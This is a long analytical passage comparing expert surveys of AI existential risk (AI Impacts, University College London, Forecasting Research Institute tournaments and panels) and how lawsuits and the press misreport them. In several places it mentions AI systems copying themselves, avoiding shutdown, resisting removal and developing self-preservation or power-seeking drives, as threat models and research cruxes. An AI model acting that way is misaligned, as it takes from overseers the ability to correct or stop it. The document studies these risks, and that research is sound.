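None of the four questions asked about extinction alone. A researcher who answered 10 percent to the direct question may have been thinking mostly of a takeover that people survived. AI Impacts says it can't tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction. It sees some evidence that the share is low, since some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. So the headline "researchers think there's a 5 percent chance AI could wipe out humanity" is wrong about the outcome and makes a median sound like an opinion that researchers share.

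### Ten invented researchers

Suppose ten researchers answer the direct question with 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 90 percent. A journalist could truthfully report that the median answer was 5 percent, that the average was 14.3 percent, or that 40 percent of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, and many readers would think these figures came from three different surveys.

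The average is high mainly because one researcher said 90 percent, an answer that contributes 9 of the 14.3 points. The median and the share would be the same if she had said 20 percent.

| Change to the answers | Median | Mean | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 14.3% | 40% |
| The most worried researcher says 20% instead of 90% | 5% | 7.3% | 40% |
| Two researchers say 10% instead of 5% | 10% | 15.3% | 60% |

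Which number to use depends on what the reader wants to know. The median best describes a researcher in the middle of the field. The share measures how common it is to take the danger fairly seriously. The mean is useful to someone who has to make a decision and doesn't know which researcher to believe. If she picked one of the ten at random and adopted that person's estimate, her overall probability of catastrophe would be 14.3 percent. But eight of the ten gave a lower number, so it would be odd to call that the typical view.

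Small changes in wording also matter. Four of the ten gave answers of 10 percent or more, but only two gave answers of more than 10 percent. Grace and colleagues use both phrases, although their chart counts answers of 10 percent or higher. Because so many people choose round numbers, saying "more than 10 percent" could seriously overstate how many answered above 10 percent.

Reporters also confuse the median with the mean. IFLScience called the 5 percent figure from the 2023 round the mean, but the mean answer to that question was more than three times as high.

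### Did researchers become twice as worried?

The median answer to the direct question doubled from 5 to 10 percent between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. People tend to answer 5 or 10 percent and seldom anything in between, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other, much as happened when two of the invented researchers changed their answers.

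Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts combined the answers to all three direct questions in 2024, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. In 2023, the figures for the separate questions were between 41 and 51 percent. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but "twice as worried" is an exaggeration. In 2024, 26 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 25 percent, so high estimates are not limited to a tiny fringe.

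A year earlier, a reader could have drawn the opposite conclusion. On the question about long-run effects, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 percent in 2022 to 9 percent in 2023, and the share of respondents who said 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. The median stayed at 5 percent. GPT-4, the pause letter and the statement on extinction all came out in 2023. That year's survey covered more conferences, but researchers who had published at the original two conferences gave very similar answers to everyone else.

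### What else the respondents thought

A person who gives a 10 percent chance of catastrophe may still expect AI to do more good than harm. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely good outcome.

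The respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 what pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34 percent chose faster, 34 percent chose slower and 29 percent chose the current pace. Support for "much slower" rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 9 percent. Respondents agreed far more about AI safety research, which 72 percent wanted society to prioritise more.

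*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. Opinion may have changed after the incidents of 2026. The difference could also come from the sample, or from asking about frontier AI instead of AI progress in general.

### The University College London survey

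Sceptics often cite a survey that seems to contradict AI Impacts. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", because they thought that surveys asking for predictions hid how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. Only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk.

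In summer 2024 the team sent survey invitations to 99,516 people who had written AI papers. Recipients began 7,595 surveys, and the team analysed 4,260 completed ones, about three quarters of them from people at universities or research organisations. The team sorted the 3,718 written answers to the open question into about 50 categories, with up to three categories per answer.

The exact figure for existential risk is 3.4 percent. The team counted some related worries separately, including whether people can align and control AI (4.0 percent), superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Adding all of these would bring the total to at most 12 percent, and probably less because some answers fall into more than one category. Only the disempowerment answers clearly match the outcome in AI Impacts' question,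 and adding just those would bring the total to at most 4.4 percent.

The 3 percent figure is accurate, but the question was about people's greatest worry. Even the most common worry, malicious use, came up in only 10.6 percent of answers, and existential risk ranked about sixteenth. Only 0.9 percent mentioned fraud and 1.2 percent mentioned security, yet when the same researchers could choose several harms from a list, cybercrime was among their top three. A harm can therefore seem likely and important to many people without being their greatest worry.

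O'Donovan and colleagues see their result as a sign that researchers mostly think of AI as a normal technology. That may be true of many respondents, but the survey doesn't show that they think an existential catastrophe is impossible or even very unlikely, because it included no question about how likely one is. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, 5 percent mentioned worries about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not.

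Still, someone who really believed that AI had a 10 percent chance of ending humanity would naturally mention that before biased software or exaggerated advertising. Some researchers may think of the catastrophe as distant, since AI Impacts' main question has no deadline. Others may have produced a number to answer a survey question and then not thought about it again. The University College London result is a good reason to doubt that most of the people behind the 10 percent median hold a firm belief that affects what they worry about, though it doesn't refute the median itself.

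AI Impacts' own data show a similar pattern. In 2024, 83 percent of its respondents thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with only 46 percent for a powerful AI system with the wrong goals.

Grace considers the University College London methods weaker than her own. The 4,260 completed surveys amount to about 4 percent of the people invited, whereas 15 percent answered hers in 2023. She also notes that O'Donovan's team left out 20 percent of completed surveys. The team says it used only those from people who had ticked a consent box. AI Impacts' advantage has since shrunk, as its 2024 survey had a 10 percent response rate and it removed 23 percent of the responses.

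### Surveys about other disasters

In the NLP Community Metasurvey, a 2022 survey of researchers in language technology, 36 percent agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This result isn't equivalent to the AI Impacts figures, though people sometimes quote them together as if they measured the same thing. Two people who both put the chance at 1 percent could reasonably disagree about whether that makes a catastrophe plausible. An all-out nuclear war would also probably leave survivors, so someone could agree with the statement and still think that AI will never cause extinction.

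*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about disasters much smaller than extinction over the next five years. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm from 18 of the 24 kinds of risk. Here "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

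In a question closer to AI Impacts', the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 percent. Others thought it was low, and some said that nobody knew enough to estimate it. A survey that reports only numbers can easily leave out this last group, although their answer is sensible.

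### Objection: worried people are more likely to reply

Five out of six people AI Impacts reached in 2023 did not take part in its survey. If people who fear AI were much more likely to answer, the results would overstate how worried the whole field is. Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a version of AI Impacts' question to people attending a Harvard event on the subject, and their mean answer before the event was 50.5 percent, though the format and wording also differed slightly.

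AI Impacts tries to reduce this bias by writing to every author it can find and offering each of them $50. Its 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". People could still have recognised the organisation or left after reading the opening questions. But about 95 percent of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.

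The best test of whether AI safety enthusiasts produced the 2023 result is to look separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts did this and found that their median was also 5 percent, which makes that explanation very unlikely.

The test can't show what people who refused to take part believe. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he disliked their perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. When AI Impacts asked non-respondents for their reasons in 2024, only 12 people gave any, and two of them mentioned similar objections. Grace roughly estimates that such objections could account for 10 percent of non-respondents, though she doubts the share is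 that high.

In 2023, 57.8 percent of respondents gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome. Suppose that some invited researchers didn't reply because they thought the danger was negligible, and that the other non-respondents had the same views as the respondents. The true median would fall below 5 percent if these sceptics made up more than 13.5 percent of everyone invited, because 0.578 × (1 − 0.135) is 0.5. That is about 16 percent of the people who didn't reply. Grace's figure is lower than this, but not by much.

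The 10 percent median from 2024 is much more fragile. Only 51 percent of respondents said 10 percent or more, so if sceptics who didn't respond made up just 2 percent of the people invited, the true median would be below 10 percent, though probably still at least 5 percent.

Some biases make the danger look smaller. In 2023, researchers who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were less likely to reply, and those who replied gave higher estimates of the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts leaves out the leading conferences on AI ethics. Researchers there might be more worried about discrimination and less about extinction, but they would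 have to be surveyed to find out.

### Objection: the questions are loaded

Dietterich said that many of the questions come from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that require respondents to assume that machines will one day surpass humans at every task, which not all researchers expect. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

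Dietterich is right about the assumption, but it can't explain the higher numbers. The three direct questions don't include it, and the one question that does had the lowest mean of the four. Half the respondents also answered questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday harms before they saw any mention of extinction.

Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer, because people who picture different events when they read the question are not really estimating the same thing. Naming a mechanism might not help, since the question that named one, loss of control, got higher answers. A survey could ask separately about each step in a threat model, such as whether developers will build a misaligned system and whether it could resist removal. That would show where researchers disagree, but it would make the questionnaire much longer.

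O'Donovan and colleagues object to the whole approach because it treats AI researchers as if they had special access to the future. Grace replies that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about an existential catastrophe. A survey can test that claim even if no one can predict the future, and hers shows it is false.

### Objection: 5 percent is just a way of saying "small"

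People who rarely work with small probabilities may say 5 percent when they mean something tiny. The best evidence is a 2023 experiment in which Ezra Karger and colleagues gave college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The resulting estimates of the existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than when people answered in the usual way.

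If the same thing happened with AI researchers, a median of 5 percent could drop to about 1 in 20 million. Grace thinks this is unlikely. Someone who meant one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would more naturally write 0 or 1 than 5. Many respondents also gave answers well above 10 percent, which can't all be clumsy ways of writing a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher estimates, even though they would have had more time to notice that a number was absurdly high.

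These are good arguments, but AI Impacts could test them directly by giving half of its next respondents the "1 in X" format. AI researchers use probabilities at work, so the format would probably affect them less than it affected the graduates. But even a tenfold drop would matter a lot to a judge or legislator.

### Objection: AI researchers are not forecasters

Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting in general, and their own results give reasons to doubt the forecasts. In 2023 respondents thought machines had an even chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A separate group, asked about every *occupation*, gave 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. In 2024 the dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, still 56 years apart.

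The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Some people gave the year by which they expected a 50 percent chance of machines surpassing humans at every task, and the average answer was 17 years away. Others gave the probability for particular years, and their answers implied that the 50 percent point was 34 years away. The change of format doubled the forecast, so neither figure is precise.

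AI Impacts answers that the average of many poor guesses can be better than any one of them. This is often true when people's mistakes are independent. When people guess the number of sweets in a jar, for example, some guess too high and others too low, so the errors cancel. But AI researchers read the same papers and talk to one another, so they may well be wrong in the same direction. A larger survey would then measure their shared opinion more accurately, but that opinion would be no closer to the truth. People with proven forecasting records have answered similar questions ("Do forecasters and safety specialists agree, and why do experts differ?").

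Grace also argues, more convincingly, that governments can't avoid guessing about AI, because even leaving it alone depends on a guess about how dangerous it is. She recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates and as a reason for more careful study. Dietterich similarly told Scientific American that researchers needed funding to assess each risk and benefit carefully, and that he doubted most survey respondents had done so.

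### Objection: the sponsors want alarming results

Some of AI Impacts' money has come from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has put a lot of money into reducing existential risks. Critics suspect that this influences the survey. Grace replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money pays respondents, to attract people who don't care about the subject as well as those who do. She has also written an essay on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity.

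The team registered its analysis plan before collecting the 2023 data, published the full list of questions and later released code for a reanalysis. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published both the 2016 and the 2023 surveys. These safeguards make it fairly difficult to invent or selectively report numbers.

A sponsor's interests can affect what a survey asks about. AI Impacts wanted to know about extinction and got a median of 5 or 10 percent, while the University College London team wanted to challenge the prominence of that subject and got 3 percent. Both teams may have been honest. A group with no stake in the argument could resolve more of it by asking the same researchers both questions.

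## Do forecasters and safety specialists agree, and why do experts differ?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has put questions like those of AI Impacts to superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. In one of its studies, in 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 percent. The two groups spent months trying to persuade each other, but few people changed their minds.

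### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI and the others in biological, nuclear, climate or general long-run risks. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, and later exchanged arguments with the other group. The institute offered prizes for persuasive written reasoning.

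Unlike most surveys, the tournament had separate questions about extinction and lesser disasters, as the economist Ezra Karger explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. A catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of humanity died within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians:

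| AI causes | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The groups disagreed most about the near future. The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was about 8 times the superforecasters' for 2100, but 200 times theirs for 2030. Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 at no more than a quarter of the chance of catastrophe, so most participants apparently expected people to survive even an AI catastrophe.

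Despite their low estimates, the superforecasters considered AI an important risk. They thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction through AI was about five times as likely as extinction through nuclear war. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

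Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored highest. The hope is that people who are good at this are also good at predicting the future. High scorers in both groups tended to see less danger. The five top-scoring AI experts gave a median estimate of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, lower than the median for all superforecasters.

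Five people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored higher because they predicted one another's forecasts well, and that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. If they all made the same mistake, it would raise their reciprocal scores.

#### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, whereas ideal reasoners who shared all their evidence would be expected to converge. They suggest participants did this especially when forecasting distant dates, when nobody would soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated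 how worried other participants were about the long run.

Some participants gave more ordinary reasons in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The work was tiring, feedback could take more than a week, and one person doubted that a comment thread suited such complicated arguments. A reader pointed out that 51 percent of the experts and 19 percent of the superforecasters dropped out. The experts who stayed may already have been unusually interested in existential risk. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

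### Who made better short-term forecasts?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups' accuracy about the first few years, using the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by then. Superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, so the comparison gives readers little reason to trust one group's long-term forecasts more than the other's. Individual members of both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

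Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters were further off. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

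This is evidence against the superforecasters, but the climate questions show why it may be weak evidence. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50. It cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts were further off. Perhaps specialists generally expect their own technology to advance quickly, and AI happened to advance even faster than its specialists expected.

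The superforecasters' doubts about AI progress also explain only part of their low estimates of extinction. After the tournament, the institute asked some of the participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' figure had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was now six times as high. (The follow-up question covered extinction from any cause, so the comparison is approximate.)

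Across all participants, the institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and how likely they thought the various long-term disasters were. The results therefore give no good reason to favour either the 0.38 percent or the 3 percent estimate.

### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together eleven sceptics of AI risk and eleven people concerned about it, and asked them to find out why they disagreed so strongly. It published the results in 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk". Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by people in effective altruism, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

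In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median sceptic initially put the chance that AI would cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. After eight weeks of reading, written debate and video calls, the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent. Many participants said the changes to their estimates were unrelated to the arguments they had heard.

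The institute had chosen these people because they disagreed, so their estimates do not represent the views of superforecasters or AI experts in general. The estimates are more useful for studying why such people disagree. Lack of effort was not the reason, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

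#### The search for cruxes

Participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would most change their estimates, and wanted ones that would be answered by 2030 rather than 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could, for example, copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, because they wanted real demonstrations, while its absence would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities.

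Even so, the institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or about 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating a typical pair of participants. Progress on many ordinary AI abilities and AI's near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the kind of real event that might change a sceptic's mind. But the agents did not show that they could avoid being shut down, so a sceptic could become somewhat more worried and still consider the METR question unanswered.

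The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned participants' best questions were about whether researchers would learn to align AI with human intentions, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that harmfully seek power. A breakthrough in alignment research could therefore reassure the concerned participants but hardly affect the sceptics.

#### Where the groups agreed

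Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90 percent among the sceptics and 88 percent in the concerned group. The institute also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group said 2045, but the sceptics said 2450. The sceptics thought that machines might still lack physical abilities or need people for many remaining tasks.

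Their estimates were also much closer over the next thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40 percent chance, and the sceptics 30 percent, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being. So the groups disagree partly about whether the danger will come this century. The sceptics' estimates also varied with the severity of the outcome. When the institute asked about the death of more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median was 1 percent, about eight times their estimate for an existential catastrophe. The concerned group's median was 32 percent.

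#### What each side takes as normal

Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of large mammals, which died out on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. For example, if an argument for extinction has five steps, each with an 80 percent chance of being right given the ones before, the chance that all five are right is about 33 percent. He thought that if a long argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough.

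But the concerned group's summary of its position began with the claim that *avoiding* extinction requires many things to go right. If it requires five things, each with an 80 percent chance, the chance of survival is about 33 percent. Multiplying probabilities can therefore support either side, depending on which outcome requires many events. Another reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out the claim that survival requires many things to go right, which suggests that the sceptics understood the other side's arguments slightly less well than the institute thought.

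### The LEAP panel

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys the same people about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members about catastrophe in May and June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face attack. It used the tournament's threshold, the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and published no forecast for extinction. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 a 2 percent chance if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and a 10 percent chance if it progresses rapidly. Slow progress means that AI remains a capable assistant, while rapid progress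 means that by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

Experts also thought rapid progress would make AI the main danger of the century. In that case, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15 percent and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. Forecasters thought faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

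The LEAP experts seem less worried than the AI experts in the tournament, who gave a 12 percent chance without assuming rapid progress. The difference is somewhat surprising because AI has advanced a great deal since 2022. The most likely explanation is that the tournament attracted experts who were already interested in existential risk.

Superforecasters doubted that AI would kill a large part of humanity, but they were more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, and the median member of the public 35 percent.

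Panel members have also changed their minds about how important AI will be. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be "the technology of the century" rose from 38 percent in the first wave to 53 percent in the eighth. Watching AI develop for months may persuade people more than debating it for as long, although people can expect AI to be important without expecting it to be deadly.

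### People who work on existential risk

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to let the organisers publish their answers, which ranged from 5 to 95 percent. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent.

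The question did not mention AI, so respondents could include risks such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Like AI Impacts' question, it also combined extinction with disempowerment. One respondent commented that the chance of extinction itself was below 10 percent but that permanent disempowerment was quite likely. Others said they would not count a future without human control as disempowerment if human values still shaped it.

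The bigger problem is that people who attend such a summit are self-selected, because people rarely devote their careers to a danger they think negligible. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers, 900 put the risk at 2 percent and 100 put it at 30 percent. If 1 percent of the first group and half of the second go to work on the danger, the new field has 9 people who say 2 percent and 50 who say 30 percent. The median estimate rises from 2 percent among the original 1,000 to 30 percent in the new field, although nobody has lied or changed their mind.

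The summit's organisers acknowledged that their sample probably leaned towards concern. Critics added that the organisers had invited people partly because of their views, and that some attendees had answered after reading memos by well-known members of the community. The organisers replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. But one critic thought the sample underrepresented researchers around Eliezer Yudkowsky and campaigners for a pause in AI development, many of whom would presumably have given higher numbers.

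The attendees may still be right. Volcanologists probably worry about volcanoes more than other geologists do, and they also know more about them. But the survey mainly measures how worried people already working on the problem are, so it is a poor guide to what someone without a prior opinion would conclude from the evidence.

### Does learning the arguments make people worry?

Severin Field, a research fellow in Cambridge, thought sceptics might simply know too little about AI safety. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people, about 10 percent of those he had emailed. Most of those he emailed had written papers for the NeurIPS conference, but he also included PhD students and fellows in AI safety. He reported how far respondents agreed with various statements, not how likely they thought extinction was.

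Many had little knowledge of basic safety concepts. "Instrumental convergence" is the term for the idea, familiar from the loss-of-control argument, that AI systems with very different goals would tend to avoid being switched off. Yet 63 percent of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The figure was 58 percent for "scalable oversight", which means ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people, and 33 percent for the alignment problem itself. (Field's abstract claims that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

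Respondents who knew these terms tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The pattern could also arise because people who are already worried choose to read about AI safety and learn its vocabulary, while people who find the first argument they encounter silly have little reason to learn the terms for others.

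#### Testing the two explanations

The link between knowledge and concern is fairly weak. Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks, with a correlation of −0.23. Even if familiarity is the cause, it accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in agreement (0.23 squared).

Safety researchers could also explain much of the pattern. They made up about 9 percent of the sample, or at most ten people, and Field found most of them through a safety fellowship. About 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, and roughly four of them agreed that people can always switch AI off. If ten of the 25 were safety researchers and none of them agreed, then four of the other 15 did, or 27 percent. Excluding the safety researchers would then shrink the gap with less knowledgeable respondents from 26 points to about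 14, so a few people who chose to work on safety could account for almost half of it. The numbers are too small for a firm conclusion.

The best way to separate the explanations is to teach people the arguments and see whether they become more worried. Field tried this by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three warned about dangerous technology, including one by Stuart Russell on AI alignment, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. The test was weak because one extract that takes less than five minutes to read is unlikely to change an experienced researcher's settled opinion, and because only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 per text.

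Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain the concerned group's case, but their median estimate rose by only 0.02 percentage points. This is strong evidence that some well-informed people remain unconvinced. It is weaker evidence about researchers who have never thought about the question, because the institute deliberately recruited people with firm views.

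Knowing the vocabulary is also a poor measure of understanding. Among Field's respondents, 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, although most barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". They had met the idea elsewhere or worked it out themselves. More than 40 percent had little or no knowledge of two technical terms from machine learning, so not knowing a specialist term doesn't make someone ignorant of the whole field.

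The evidence fits the second explanation better, at least for people who already have an opinion. But both explanations can be true. A student might become slightly worried after a lecture, read more because of that, and end up working on AI safety, while her equally clever friend loses interest. To measure the effect of the reading itself, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a full course on AI risk, ideally one with good sceptical readings, and ask for their estimates again a year later.

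### Estimates by group

Figures are medians unless the table gives another measure. Only rows with the same outcome and period are directly comparable.

| Group | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, ESPAI 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI | none | 5%; mean 16.2% | 1,321 |
| AI researchers, ESPAI 2024 | Same | none | 10%; mean 18.3% | 1,580 in the whole survey |
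| AI researchers, University College London, 2024 | Existential risk named as greatest worry | none | 3.4% of answers; not a probability | 3,718 |
| Superforecasters, tournament, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | by 2100 | 0.38% | 88 |
| AI experts, tournament, 2022 | Same | by 2100 | 3% | 29 |
| Superforecasters, tournament, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | by 2100 | 2.13% | 88 |
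| AI experts, tournament, 2022 | Same | by 2100 | 12% | 30 |
| Sceptics, adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Extinction or collapse of civilisation from AI | by 2100 | 0.12% | 11 |
| Concerned participants, adversarial collaboration, 2023 | Same | by 2100 | 20% | 11 |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years | by 2100 | 2% | panel of 339 |
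| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Same | by 2100 | 10% | panel of 339 |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | before 2100 | 25%; mean 34% | 59 |
| Harvard audience before the event, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | none | 40–60% range; mean 50.5% | self-selected audience |
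| Experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Catastrophic harm, such as more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030 | at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks | 272 |

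## Do lawsuits and campaigns represent expert opinion accurately?

Lawyers and campaigners who write about extinction usually start from real surveys and quotations, and most of their errors come from shortening these sources. For example, they report an estimate for "extinction or permanent disempowerment" as an estimate for extinction alone, or a chief executive's joke as an announcement. People who want to play down the danger also make mistakes, sometimes with the same survey.

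### From a survey question to a plane crash

In June 2023, Clarkson Law Firm, representing the plaintiffs in P.M. v. OpenAI, the class action over ChatGPT's training data, compared the defendants' development of AI to putting society on a plane. The firm wrote that "over half of the surveyed AI experts" gave this plane at least a 10 percent chance of "crashing and killing everyone on board".

The lawyers' footnote leads to *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), a *New York Times* essay from that March. Yuval Noah Harari is a historian, and Harris and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology. They asked readers whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who built it saw a 10 percent chance of a crash. In the next paragraph, they described a survey of "over 700 top academics and researchers", half of whom had put the chance of "human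 extinction (or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment)" at 10 percent or more.

The essay links to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which 738 researchers answered. AI Impacts asked only a random subset of them how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median answer was 10 percent. Mathias Sundin, who writes for the news site Warp News, checked the data and reported in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that this question received 162 answers, 81 of them at 10 percent or higher.

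| Step | Who answered | Outcome | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey question, 2022 | 162 of 738 respondents | Extinction or similar disempowerment because people cannot control AI | Half |
| Essay, March 2023 | "over 700" | Extinction or similar disempowerment from "future A.I. systems" | "Half" |
| Lawyers' footnote, June 2023 | "over 700", quoting the essay | Same as in the essay | "Half" |
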